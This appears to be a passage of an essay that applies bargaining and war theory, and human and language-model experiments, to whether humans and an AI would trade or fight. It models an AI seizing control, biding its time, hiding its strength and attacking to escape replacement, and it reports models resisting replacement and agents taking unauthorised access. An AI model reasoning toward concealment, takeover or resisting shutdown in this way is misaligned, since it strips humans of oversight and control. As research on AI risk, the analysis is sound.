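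In this model, war doesn't interrupt trade, whereas an AI that sold its services to humans would lose its customers in a war. The model therefore doesn't refute Salib and Goldstein's case for trade, but it shows a danger that their payoffs leave out. If trade made data centres and power stations far more valuable, both sides would have more reason to arm in order to control them.

### Holding out for a better bargain

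Fearon argued in 1998 that patience can also delay a deal that both sides would keep. When the future matters more to both sides, agreements are easier to enforce, but each side also has more reason to hold out for good terms, because those terms will matter for longer.

Suppose two sides could split 6 per period either 4 to 2 or 2 to 4, and get nothing until they agree. A side with a δ of 0.9 that expected its opponent to give in eventually would accept up to 6 periods of deadlock to get 4 instead of 2. With a δ of 0.99, it would accept up to 68. If both sides reasoned this way and were very patient, they could be deadlocked for a long time before they began to cooperate. Even without war, deadlock leaves the dispute open while the balance of power may be changing.

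### A rival that is getting stronger

In a preventive war, a declining side attacks because it expects to be weaker later. Powell shows that such wars result from a commitment problem. The rising side wants to avoid an attack while it is still weak, so it offers generous terms. But the declining side knows that the rising side can demand better terms for itself once it is strong.

Suppose humans and an AI divide a prize of 1 per period. Humans would have an 80% chance of winning a war today but only a 30% chance from the next period on, and a war would destroy a fifth of the prize in every period. If humans strike now, they can expect 0.64 per period, worth 0.64/(1 − δ). The most that the AI can offer them today is the entire prize, which is 1. If it later uses its new strength to push them down to what they could get by fighting, they will receive 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24, per period. Humans therefore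 prefer to strike if

0.64/(1 − δ) > 1 + 0.24δ/(1 − δ),

which holds when δ is above about 0.47. In this case it is the humans' patience that causes the war. Impatient humans would take the whole prize today and not worry about tomorrow.

The result depends on humans later getting only what they could expect from fighting. Powell's own calculation is more favourable to peace because it assumes that the declining side can keep everything except what the rising side could win by fighting. The AI could then expect 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56, from war, so humans would keep 0.44 per period. To get that much, humans would have to be ready to fight over any worse offer, and the AI would have to believe they were. Even then, humans prefer to strike if their δ is above about 0.64.

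| Humans' discount factor | Strike now | Wait, then get 0.24 per period | Wait, then get 0.44 per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 1.10 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.24 | 1.44 |
| 0.7 | 2.13 | 1.56 | 2.03 |
| 0.9 | 6.40 | 3.16 | 4.96 |

Even an uncertain shift in power can lead to a fight. The political scientist Dustin Tingley points out that a side has more reason to choose a wasteful fight the more it values the future, or the more firmly it believes that the bad period will arrive. In the example where humans later get only their war value, the patience threshold for striking rises from 0.47 to 0.64 if the AI has only a 50% chance of growing stronger, and to 0.9 if the chance is 10%. Very patient humans might therefore attack an AI that would probably never have become a threat.

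### How fast the balance moves

Powell's general condition compares the speed of the shift with what peace saves. Let *M*₁ and *M*₂ be the total discounted values that the rising and declining sides can each secure by fighting, and let *B* be the value of everything there is to divide. Bargaining must break down if

δ*M*₁(next period) − *M*₁(now) > *B* − [*M*₁(now) + *M*₂(now)].

The left-hand side measures how much the rising side gains in strength, and the right-hand side measures what both sides save by not fighting. If war destroys a fifth of the prize in every period and both sides are very patient, the condition holds when the rising side's chance of winning grows by more than 25 percentage points in one period. In the example, it grew by 50 points. If it grew by 10 points per period for five periods, the AI would end up just as strong, but the condition would never hold.

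A slow shift can still cause a war if the rising side has all the bargaining power. If humans' chance of winning fell from 80% to 70% and the AI always left them with only what they could expect from fighting, humans would prefer to strike at any δ above about 0.82. Powell explains that a side with more bargaining power keeps more of what is saved by avoiding war, which cushions it against an unfavourable shift.

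A concession can itself shift the balance of power. Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967 were military assets as well as territory, so whoever gained them could go on to demand more. According to Powell, Fearon showed in 1996 that the side making such concessions may keep making them without ever fighting if each one is small and changes the balance only slightly. War becomes a danger when a single concession, such as a mountain pass or river crossing, sharply changes the chances of winning. If war destroys a fifth of everything and the conceding side has the bargaining power, that change must be at least 25 percentage points to make war certain between very patient rivals. If the side demanding the concession has the bargaining power, a change of any size is enough.

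A first-strike advantage has the same effect, because a side that negotiates gives its opponent the chance to attack first. Suppose each of two equal rivals would win 65% of the time if it attacked first and 35% if the other did, and fighting would destroy a fifth of the prize. Powell's condition for fighting then holds when δ is above about 0.92. Less patient rivals could still find a deal, because what they receive while they negotiate counts for more to them.

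### War between humans and AI

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) applies these ideas to the kind of AI that he and Salib considered, which has roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with human goals. He thinks such systems and humanity are unusually likely to fight.

Humans and AI systems may fight because they disagree about who would win. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test doesn't show how likely it is to win a war, and there have been no wars between humans and AI to learn from. Biological weapons may not harm a machine. People who think of AI systems as docile tools may also assume that humans would win, and so see no reason to bargain.

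AI systems also keep improving, and Goldstein gives three reasons to expect large shifts in power as a result: more computing power and data make models predictably better, some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew, and AI systems may increasingly improve themselves. This gives humans a motive to attack before the AI grows stronger, which he compares to Israel's motive for attacking an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. The AI might foresee a human attack and strike first, although a side that is growing stronger usually has reason to delay.

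These arguments show how power could shift, but not how fast the chance of winning a war would change. Goldstein says that a sudden improvement on a benchmark need not produce a similar jump on the battlefield. An AI might become much better at mathematics and still depend on power stations that humans control. But a modest gain in hacking ability could greatly change the odds if it gave the AI control of those stations.

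Even if the AI has only human-level power now, humans who expect it to become unbeatable next period can expect a payoff of zero from then on. In the earlier example, they would prefer to strike at any δ above 0.36. That calculation treats humanity as a single player, but a government that destroyed a valuable AI would bear much of the loss itself, while everyone else would be safer too. It might therefore wait for someone else to act.

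Goldstein thinks bargains over an AI's off switch or its right to improve itself would be especially hard, because any concession shifts power. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, since even a limited right would allow some shift. But Fearon's result suggests that the two sides may be able to keep bargaining if the concession can be split into steps that each change the odds only slightly. An off switch that works completely or not at all seems harder to split, like the mountain pass.

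His remedies include better measurement of AI capabilities, a cap on how fast they grow, and limits on using AI to improve AI. Better measurement would reduce disagreements about the odds, but it might also convince humans that they face an AI they would rather fight than accommodate. Powell gives a similar account of Britain's path to war in 1939, in which Britain made concessions while it was unsure how much Hitler wanted and grew readier to fight as it became confident that it could not satisfy him.

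A cap on growth would directly limit how fast power shifts. In the example, it would have to keep the AI's chance of winning from rising by more than 25 percentage points in the time it takes to renegotiate. Humans would also need enough bargaining power to keep a share of what peace saved. The cap would have to bind rival companies and governments, each of which might gain by breaking it.

Goldstein also worries that a war would be hard to limit. Human enemies have often respected obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons, partly because each side can answer a breach in kind. An AI may have no cities or civilians that humans could offer to spare in return. The risk of total war raises the expected damage, which makes a deal more attractive. But it also makes victory more likely to leave the loser unable to fight again, and the case for accepting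 heavy damage once depends on that.

### Would trade rights remove the motive to strike first?

Salib and Goldstein reply that rights to make contracts and own property avoid this problem because, unlike purely protective rights, they make both sides richer. Goldstein notes in his paper on war that a rising power with a productive trading relationship may have less reason to demand new terms.

To test this, suppose trade adds a fixed amount to the prize of 1 in every peaceful period, and war ends trade for good. Humans' chance of winning still falls from 80% to 30%. Very patient humans will wait only if they expect more than 0.64 per period after the shift.

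| How the two sides later divide what peace saves and what trade adds | Gain from trade needed per period |
|---|---|
| Humans get all of it | More than 0.2 |
| They divide it equally | More than 0.6 |
| The AI gets all of it | No amount is enough |

Trade can therefore avert a preventive war, but only if humans can count on a share of the gains after they become the weaker side. Even if both sides prefer trade to war, a stronger AI could keep lowering what it pays for human work until humans have no more than they could get by fighting. Competition between many independent AI systems might keep wages up. But if one AI controlled most of the computing power, humans would have to rely on rules that it was strong enough to change.

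Trade could also speed up the shift in power, since an AI could invest its earnings in its own abilities. If humans' chance of winning fell to 10% instead of 30%, an equal division would keep the peace only if trade added more than 0.92 per period, nearly as much as the original prize. The duties that Salib and Goldstein would attach to AI rights, such as human oversight of self-improvement, might prevent this faster shift, but peace would then depend on those duties as much as on trade.

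### A weak AI's reason to wait

The AI's own patience has a different effect while its power is growing. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued in 2025 that a weak but patient AI has reason to wait for better odds. In the earlier seizure example, the AI gains 3 per period from trade, loses 10 and one period's trade if it attempts seizure, and gains 6 in each later period if it succeeds. Suppose an attempt would have a 55% chance of success today and a 90% chance five periods from now.

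| AI's discount factor | Trade forever | Seize now | Trade for five periods, then seize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15 | 3.2 | 13.9 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 19.7 | 35.1 |
| 0.99 | 300 | 316.7 | 513.6 |

An AI with a δ of 0.8 trades forever. One with a δ of 0.9 also has no reason to attack today, but it will attack once its odds have improved. One with a δ of 0.99 would rather attack now than trade forever, but it does far better by waiting for better odds. All three would trade for the first five periods.

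Waiting is risky for the AI if humans might shut it down or replace it. With a δ of 0.99, the AI in this example prefers to attack at once if its chance of being replaced in each period is above about 9%. Frequent replacement can therefore bring an attack forward. An early attack might still be better for humans than a later one, because they would have a 45% chance of defeating it instead of 10%. If the AI's chance of succeeding early were only 45%, rather than 55%, and the risk of replacement were small, it would wait, and humans would have time to improve their defences or change its goals.

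An AI that planned to wait would also have a reason to seem weaker than it was. States often exaggerate their strength to get better terms, but a rising power that fears a preventive attack may prefer to hide it. If the AI hid its growth, humans would miss their best chance to act. Humans who suspected concealment might also attack a harmless AI because they couldn't tell it apart from one that was waiting.

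## Experiments that lengthen the future

Researchers vary the chance that a game continues because they cannot directly change a volunteer's discount factor (δ). After each round, a computer either ends the game or starts another round, with odds that the players know. A 75% chance of another round stands in for a δ of 0.75. Raising that chance has made people more cooperative in prisoner's dilemmas and more likely to fight in games about war and bargaining.

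### Repeated prisoner's dilemmas

The first experiments gave only weak evidence that a longer expected future increases cooperation. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) traces the practice of ending games at random to a 1978 experiment by Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan. Subjects played one repeated game per condition against a programmed opponent. When the chance of another round rose from 10.5% to 89.5%, first-round cooperation increased only from 19% to 36%. In a follow-up by the same pair, people cooperated more at a 50% chance than at 89.5%.

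Later experimenters let people practise. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had 266 New York University undergraduates each play between 23 and 77 repeated games, with a new random partner for each game. Students earned 50 points for cheating a cooperator, 12 for being cheated, and 25 when both cheated. Mutual cooperation earned them 32, 40 or 48, depending on the session. The last two columns below give the share of students who cooperated in the first round, averaged over all games.

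| Payoff from mutual cooperation | Minimum δ for cooperation | 50% chance of another round | 75% chance of another round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 10% | 26% |
| 40 | 0.40 | 19% | 61% |
| 48 | 0.08 | 39% | 85% |

The longer future raised cooperation at every payoff, but only once students had some experience. It made no clear difference in the first game of a session. In that game, with 40 points for mutual cooperation, 54% of students cooperated when the chance of another round was 50%, and 37% did when it was 75%.

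In the middle row, the 50% chance of another round exceeds the minimum of 40%, yet only 19% of students cooperated. A student who opens by cooperating loses out if the partner cheats. In this condition, cooperating is the better choice only if the student thinks the partner is at least 72% likely to cooperate too. With a payoff of 48 and a 75% chance of another round, that threshold falls to 16%.

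This is the problem of the stag hunt, and it bears on Salib and Goldstein's hope that humans and AI would settle on trade because trade is risk dominant, meaning it is the better bet against a partner equally likely to cooperate or cheat. In the sessions where cooperation was risk dominant, it rose from 47% in early games to 71% in later ones. Where cooperation was possible in equilibrium but not risk dominant, it fell from 31% to 22%. Risk dominance helped, but in three of the nine sessions that had it, fewer students cooperated in the last game than in the first.

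The later survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette pools 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers. They use these data to estimate how often people would cooperate in the first round of a game with Roth and Murnighan's payoffs.

| Repeated game | 10.5% chance of another round | 50% chance | 89.5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth | 20% | 50% | 81% |

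With practice, people learn to cheat when the future is short and to cooperate when it is long, but a long future doesn't ensure cooperation. When the chance of another round was 87.5%, first-round cooperation in the seventh game was 86% in one condition but at most 35% in two others, where players stood to gain more by cheating and lose more by being cheated.

*Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) compared games that ended at random with games of a fixed, known length equal to the random games' average. People cooperated more when the end was uncertain, as backward induction would suggest. The effect of a longer future therefore does not come just from playing more rounds.

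The chance of another round is an imperfect substitute for patience. Experimenters can also make later rounds matter less by shrinking their payoffs, so two games can have the same discount rate but different expected lengths. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) compared several such methods and found that, at the same discount rate, people cheated more when they expected the game to last longer. In theory, shrinking the payoffs and lowering the chance of another round are interchangeable, but people evidently respond to them differently.

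### A fight that decides every later round

McBride and Skaperdas published the best-known test of the opposite effect in 2014. Their model has the same structure as the earlier example of armed peace, where a single fight decides who keeps the prize and ends the need for arms. If each side spends *e* per period on arms, a fight destroys an amount D once and *p* is the chance of another period, the two sides together expect to save 2*ep*/(1 − *p*) on later arms by fighting now. They do better to fight if

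2*ep*/(1 − *p*) > D, that is, *p* > D/(D + 2*e*).

The condition is the same however strong each side is, because in peacetime the stronger side can simply take a larger share.

In the experiment, 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, played in pairs for a prize of 100 points per round. Each side spent 30 points on arms and a fight destroyed another 30, so fighting earned more on average than splitting the prize if the chance of another round was above one third. The instructions avoided any talk of war, and each student chose either "split" or "flip", which stood for fighting. If both chose to split, each earned 20 points in every round. If either chose to flip, the computer picked a winner at random, who got 40 points in the first round and 100 in each later round. The loser lost 30 points in the first round and then got nothing. Each pair chose once, and the choice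 applied for as long as the game lasted.

| Chance of another round | Average earnings if both split | Average earnings if either flips | Students who flipped | Pairs in which both split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Pairs fought more often than individual players chose to, because a fight started if either player chose to flip. When the chance of another round was 50%, players chose to split 37% of the time, but only 13% of pairs settled.

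Flips increased most between no chance of another round and a 50% chance. Overall, the difference between the 50% and 75% chances was not statistically significant. Flips rose steadily, from 22% to 51% to 73%, only in the session where the chance of another round increased as the session went on. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that some students disliked the risk of losing or that the order of the conditions affected them.

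Most students who grasped the logic acted on it. When asked afterwards, 52 of the 72 students said they had been more likely to flip as the chance of another round rose, and explained why. Of these, 35 had flipped more often at both the 50% and 75% chances than in single-round games. Only 4 of the other 20 had done so.

The experiment is a better test of this logic than of how rivals treat each other. A student's choice mattered only if the partner chose to split, so students didn't have to predict what their partners would do. In effect, each student chose between a safe income and a coin toss for a much larger one. The stakes were also low, since students took home about $30 and losing a fight cost at most 75 cents. Their choices are a poor guide to whether people would fight a war that might kill them.

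The design probably understates the effect in one respect, because it fixed the cost of arms at 30 points, while rivals can usually choose how much to arm. The paper's appendix gives a formula for the case where they can choose and each side's chance of winning equals its share of all the arms. The formula implies that each side would spend 17.5 points when there is no later round, 42.5 at a 50% chance of another round and 92.5 at 75%. A longer future would therefore make an armed peace much more expensive.

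### Refusing an offer before power shifts

In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley tested the other route from a longer future to war, in which a declining side attacks while it is still strong. One player offers the other a share of a prize worth 1. If the second player refuses, each pays 0.2 and a lottery awards one of them the prize in that round and all later ones. The second player's chance of winning the lottery is 70% in the first round and 30% in every later round. With these numbers, a second player who cares only about average earnings should refuse every first-round offer if the chance of another round is above 50%.

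Thirty-six students played with a 30% chance of another round, and 36 others played with a 70% chance. Each student played with 11 partners, then with the same 11 again.

| First-round offers | Refused at a 30% chance of another round | Refused at a 70% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All offers, first 11 games | 55% | 54% |
| All offers, second 11 games | 51% | 63% |
| Offers of 0.7 or more, second 11 games | 35% | 61% |

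The evidence for more refusals overall is weak. The difference in the second row is borderline (p = 0.08 on a one-sided test), and over all 22 games the rates were 53% and 58%, a difference that could easily be chance. But the offers also differed. With a 30% chance of another round, an offer of 0.73 should have been enough, but students in those games offered only 0.63 on average even in the second set, so many of the refusals there may have been responses to low offers. Among generous offers, the longer future made a large and statistically clear difference to the refusal rate.

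As in the prisoner's dilemma, the effect appeared with practice. Tingley also ran the 70% version with undergraduates in a game theory course, some before and some after their first lecture on repeated games. The lecture covered how threats of punishment support cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Students who had heard it were 9 percentage points more likely to refuse an offer than those who had not, although a difference of zero was within the margin of error.

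### Why the same change works both ways

A longer future gives more weight to later rounds in all of these games, so its effect depends on how a hostile move changes those rounds.

In the prisoner's dilemma with 40 points for mutual cooperation, a player who cheats gains 10 points once, but loses 15 points in every later round if the partner then cheats forever. In McBride and Skaperdas's game, a fight lowers each student's points by an average of 15 in the first round and raises them by an average of 30 in every later round. A longer future repeats the 15-point loss more times in the first game and the 30-point gain more times in the second.

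The gain exists only because the winner of the fight keeps an advantage in later rounds. It would disappear if that advantage wore off and both students went back to earning 20 points a round.

| How long the winner keeps the whole prize | Chance of another round above which fighting pays |
|---|---|
| Not beyond the first round | None |
| One more round | 0.50 |
| Two more rounds | 0.37 |
| For good | 0.33 |

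If the fight settled only the first round, it wouldn't be worthwhile, however likely another round was. But fighting can be worthwhile even if the victory isn't permanent, because a couple of rounds of control are worth nearly as much here as permanent control.

That is partly because arms use up 60 of every 100 points in this game even when the two sides are at peace. If arms used up 5 points per side instead of 30, the threshold would rise from 0.33 to 0.75, and students facing a 50% chance of another round would do better to split.

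These experiments test each effect separately. Students in the prisoner's dilemmas could not eliminate a partner, and students in the split-or-flip game could not disarm the other player or punish a breach. The earlier seizure example combined the two effects, and the AI cheated at low patience, cooperated at moderate patience and seized control at high patience. To look for that pattern, an experimenter would have to offer both a small breach and a costly, permanent one in the same game. The chance of another round would also have to be well above 75%, the highest value in either conflict experiment, because the AI in that example gains from seizing control only when δ is above about 0.90.

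Tingley sees no clear reason why political leaders would respond to a longer future in the opposite way from students. That is plausible, but it concerns only the direction of the effect. The rates of conflict in these games depend on payoffs the experimenters chose, so they can't be used to estimate how often real rivals would fight.

### Language models in repeated games

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, had language models play repeated prisoner's dilemmas that differed in their chance of ending after each round. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, as in the running example, so cooperation needs at least a 50% chance of another round. Before every move, each model received the rules, the chance of ending, the match history and an instruction to maximise its total score. It then wrote a short explanation and chose to cooperate or cheat.

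Most of the tournaments began with 24 players: two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. Each tournament had five phases. After each phase, the strategies that had scored well gained copies and those that had scored badly lost them. The table shows how often each model cooperated.

| Model | 90% chance of another round | 75% chance | 25% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (OpenAI) | 81% | 80% | not run |
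| Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) | 63% | 47% | not run |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 88% | 87% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 85% | 77% | 2% |

Both Gemini models cooperated less as another round became less likely, and Gemini 2.5 Flash almost stopped cooperating when the chance fell below the threshold. By the end of that tournament, Gemini 2.5 Flash had grown from 2 copies to 16, and the only other survivor was a version of Tit for Tat that opens by cheating. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and died out by the third phase.

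Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that Gemini adapts to the length of the future and that OpenAI's models are comparatively rigid. But they ran each condition only once, and the mix of opponents changed along with the chance of a game ending. In the shortest games, Gemini increasingly met copies of itself and other players that opened by cheating. GPT-4o mini's rise to 96% cooperation in those games may not be a response to their length either. They lasted 1.3 rounds on average, so about three quarters of all moves were opening moves. A model that always opens by cooperating and sometimes retaliates later would seem more cooperative in short games even if it ignored their length.

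Gemini's play was also far from ideal when another round was likely. At a 90% chance of another round, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated with the grim trigger only 70% of the time and averaged about 22 points per match, while steady cooperation would have earned it about 29. In another game, Gemini cited the 25% chance of the game ending after each round as a reason to take short-term points. Its opponent was a forgiving version of Tit for Tat, so returning to cooperation would have earned Gemini more on average.

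The models may have been imitating what they had read. Textbooks and articles have used these payoffs for decades, and many explain that a longer future favours cooperation. Payne and Alloui-Cros reply that a model could not have learned from any text how to play against other language models under changing odds. They also point to the nearly 32,000 explanations the models wrote, many of which discuss the time horizon and the opponent's likely strategy. But a model could learn the general rule from its training text and apply it to new opponents, and the explanation it writes just before a move may not reflect how it chose that move.

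The models tested were also small, and their makers have since released much more capable ones. The experiment measured whether the models acted on a stated chance that the game would end. It didn't change their own time preference, meaning how much they cared about later points.

The models could not eliminate a partner or weaken it permanently. Strategies did die out between phases, but only through the experimenters' rule for copying players. So these tournaments belong with the prisoner's dilemma experiments and are no evidence of what a model would do if it could seize control.

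McBride and Skaperdas's split-or-flip game would be a useful next test, preferably with unfamiliar wording and new payoffs. At a 75% chance of another round, a model that had only learned the rule that a long future favours cooperation would split, while one that calculated its average earnings would flip.

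## How patient would an AI agent be?

The experiments with language models do not show how patient an AI would be, and neither does the seizure formula, which takes the AI's discount factor (δ) as given. People who call an AI agent patient or long-sighted may mean any of four things: how much its goals discount the future, how long it expects to survive, how long a task it can complete, or the period over which its training rewarded it.

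An AI can have one of these four properties without the others. For example, an AI might want as many paperclips as possible to exist in the year 2100 and not care when they are made. The same AI might expect humans to switch it off next week, fail at any job that would take a person more than an hour, and have trained only on ten-minute tasks. Only time preference and expected survival enter the effective discount factor.

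### Skill at long tasks

The research organisation METR (2026) defines a model's "time horizon" as the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long skilled people take. It put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. AI systems usually finish the tasks they succeed at much faster than a person would. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also points out that the figure doesn't measure how long an agent can act on its own.

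Time horizons are also 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that rely on vision than for software tasks. A model's concern for the future presumably doesn't vary that much between types of task, so time horizons must measure skill.

Skill still affects the choice between trade and seizure. A takeover would be a long, difficult task, so an AI that was better at long tasks would be more likely to succeed. In the earlier seizure example, raising the chance of success from 55% to 90% lowered the threshold for δ from 0.98 to 0.84. An AI could therefore become more dangerous as its time horizon grew, even if its patience stayed the same.

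### Does a backup make an AI patient?

Thompson thinks backups would make a superintelligence patient because most of its existence would lie ahead of it. But a long life only makes an agent more likely to be around for a later payoff, and doesn't make it care more about that payoff. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) note in *Why wait?*, a study of waiting decisions in biology, economics and machine learning, that the risk of death accounts for only a tenth to a hundredth of the discounting observed in humans and animals. By those figures, an immortal human would still be nearly as impatient as the rest of us. Backups would not remove the other sources of human impatience, though an AI may lack them for other reasons.

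Also, a backup prolongs an AI's working life only if somebody runs it. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, but it still takes models out of service. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, it retired Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 between 12 and 14 months after the dates in their names, and it has scheduled Opus 4.5 for retirement in January 2027, after about 15 months.

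Suppose an AI has no time preference, cares only about what happens while it is in service, and expects to last 13 months on average, with the same risk of retirement each month. Its effective discount factor is then about 0.38 per year. Under Salib and Goldstein's payoffs, trade is worth more than an attack only if the discount factor is at least 0.80 per year, even with daily rounds of trade.

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, so in practice retirement does not come at random. An AI that knew its last day and cared about nothing afterwards would be like a player who knows which round of a repeated game is the last, so the loss of future trade could not deter it at the end.

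Much therefore depends on when an AI's concern stops.

| The AI cares about results until | How long its future lasts |
|---|---|
| The end of its current task | Often minutes or hours |
| The retirement of its model | 12 to 15 months for the Claude models above |
| The loss of its stored weights | At least as long as Anthropic exists |
| No particular time | No limit |

An AI in the last row might give great weight to the next century while expecting to work for only a year.

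### A short life need not act like impatience

In the earlier example, the AI gains 3 per period from trade. If it seizes instead, it loses 10 now and then gains 4.5 per period on average. At a δ of 0.85, trade is worth 3/0.15 = 20 and seizure is worth 0.85 × 4.5/0.15 − 10 = 15.5, so the AI trades.

Now suppose humans have a 10% chance of replacing the AI in each period of peace, and a successful takeover ends this risk. The effective discount factor for trade falls to 0.85 × 0.9, or 0.765, which lowers the value of trade to about 12.8. Seizure is still worth 15.5, so the AI attacks.

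| Risk of replacement | Value of trade | Value of seizure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15.5 |
| 10% per period, whatever the AI does | 12.8 | 4.6 |
| 10% per period under trade only | 12.8 | 15.5 |

In the middle row, the risk acts like impatience. It reduces every later payoff, which lowers the value of seizure more because its benefits come later. In the bottom row, however, seizure lets the agent escape the risk.

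The calculation assumes that the AI collects the current period's 3 before humans can replace it, gets nothing once they have, and doesn't care what its replacement achieves. It also assumes that the risk of replacement is constant, however well the AI behaves, and that the AI can attempt the takeover at once and has no better way to avoid replacement. As before, the 4.5 allows for a 25% chance of failure.

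With these numbers, attacking becomes the better choice once the risk of replacement exceeds about 5% per period. At a risk of 10%, the threshold for δ falls from about 0.90 to 0.83. An AI with a 45% chance of success, which previously had no reason to attack at any δ, would now attack if its δ were above about 0.91.

The risk of replacement can also bring an attack forward, as in the earlier example of an AI waiting for better odds. Tannira and Bettencourt derive a general rule that it is best to leave a growing reward uncollected for as long as it grows faster than the discount rate, which includes any risk of losing the chance to collect. In one of their examples, the reward grows by the same amount each period. At a discount rate of 5%, it is best to collect after 20 periods. With an added 10% risk per period of losing the reward, it would be best to collect after fewer than seven.

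Developers could weaken this motive by training an AI to be neutral about how long it runs. Researchers did this with simple agents in the coin-collecting experiments described earlier and in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. If the same training worked on advanced systems, an AI would not attempt a takeover merely to avoid replacement, but it might still attempt one for the larger income.

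### Would a successor count?

An AI that cares about results, and not about who achieves them, loses little if its replacement has the same goals. In the example above, if each replacement has a 50% chance of sharing the AI's goals and continuing the trade, the value of trade rises from 12.8 to 15.6, just above the value of seizure. If the AI were certain that its replacements would share its goals, trade would be worth 20 again.

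Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) gives reasons to expect a low chance that an AI's successor will share its goals. The paper is about "early schemers", AIs that secretly work towards their own goals but are too weak to take over. An AI that cares about its own welfare gains nothing from a successor's welfare. If training leaves a model's goals largely to chance, two models will rarely end up with the same goals, and developers could vary the training data to make a match even less likely.

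The AI could try to pass on its goals by secretly influencing its successor's training. But even the developers, who could work openly, failed to give the AI the goals they wanted. The AI would have to work in secret and might not know exactly what it valued. A successor might also reward the AI for having helped it, but the two could not agree on this in advance.

Today's models have given mixed responses to being replaced. In fictional tests that Anthropic describes, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model that did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means but sometimes misbehaved when the test offered none. Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement when Anthropic interviewed it. Claude Opus 3 said it was at peace with retiring but hoped its "spark" would endure in future models, according to Anthropic's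 *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) inferred what models value from their choices between many pairs of outcomes. Many models put some value on the survival and spread of AIs similar to themselves. Larger models objected more to having their values changed, although the researchers say this does not show that current models actively resist such changes.

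If these answers reflect real preferences, a model should resist replacement less when its successor shares its values. But Anthropic warns that a model's answers can depend on the context of the interview and on whether the model trusts the company. A model might also be repeating what people have written about death and legacy.

### What training rewards

Developers often train AI agents by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives rewards for good results. Tannira and Bettencourt describe these agents as impatient by design, because the training method usually includes a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Developers choose this factor mostly to make computation easier. At 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value, and one 1,000 steps away for about 0.004%.

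However, the trained agent won't necessarily discount its own goals at that rate. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes AIs that want a high score for a whole training episode from AIs that want one only for their current action. The two kinds would usually behave the same way and be equally useful, but the second might be less likely to attempt a takeover. OpenAI's alignment blog describes a third possibility, in which a model might seek a grader's approval only as a means to something later, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence. A model's behavior on short tasks might not reveal which of the three kinds it is.

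Training on short tasks is therefore weak evidence that an AI has short-sighted goals. The evidence is weaker still if developers wait weeks to see how a one-hour task turned out before they score it, since that rewards the AI for the results of its work over those weeks.

Some researchers try to keep the period of reward short. David Lindner of Google DeepMind described one method, MONA, in an interview with Filan (2025). MONA trains an AI to choose each action for its immediate score, which includes a human's judgement of whether the action is a good idea overall. The human supplies the foresight, so the AI has less reason to set up a reward for itself several steps later.

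A short-sighted AI agent could still overreach in some ways. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traced unauthorised access by OpenAI's agents mainly to an interest in how their task was scored, which requires no long-range goals.

### What models choose when asked

Researchers usually measure time preference by offering a choice between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. Their results disagree even on whether language models are more patient than people. In *LLM economicus?* (2024), every model tested discounted the future more steeply than humans did, for sums of up to $1,000 and delays of a month to 50 years. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues found in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) that small models from Alibaba's Qwen family discounted 3 to 8 times less steeply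 than humans.

Both studies use hyperbolic discounting, in which a sum *x* after a delay *d* is worth *x*/(1 + *kd*) today, and a higher *k* means less patience. Rios-Sialer and colleagues give a human *k* of about 0.013 per day on the standard questionnaire they used. At that rate, $100 in a year is worth about $17 today, compared with roughly $39 to $63 for the Qwen models. The Qwen models are patient by the questionnaire's standard, but far less patient than an agent with a yearly discount factor of 0.99, for which the $100 would be worth $99.

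Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months, then worked out the later sum at which each model was indifferent. A hyperbolic curve closely fitted the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and such curves fitted larger models' answers better than smaller models'. The researchers conclude that these models place considerable weight on the future.

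The shape of an agent's discount curve alone doesn't establish how patient the agent is. If a one-year delay halves the value of $100, a ten-year delay reduces it to about $9 on a hyperbolic curve and 10 cents on an exponential one, which is the curve a constant δ produces. The hyperbolic agent cares more about the distant future, but both agents are equally impatient about next year.

A hyperbolic agent can also change its mind as a reward approaches. With a *k* of 1 per year, it prefers $120 in eleven years to $100 in ten. Ten years later, it would rather have the $100 at once than wait another year for the $120. Such an AI might sincerely agree to a long-term deal and then break it when the reward for doing so was close. The formulas in earlier sections don't allow for this kind of reversal.

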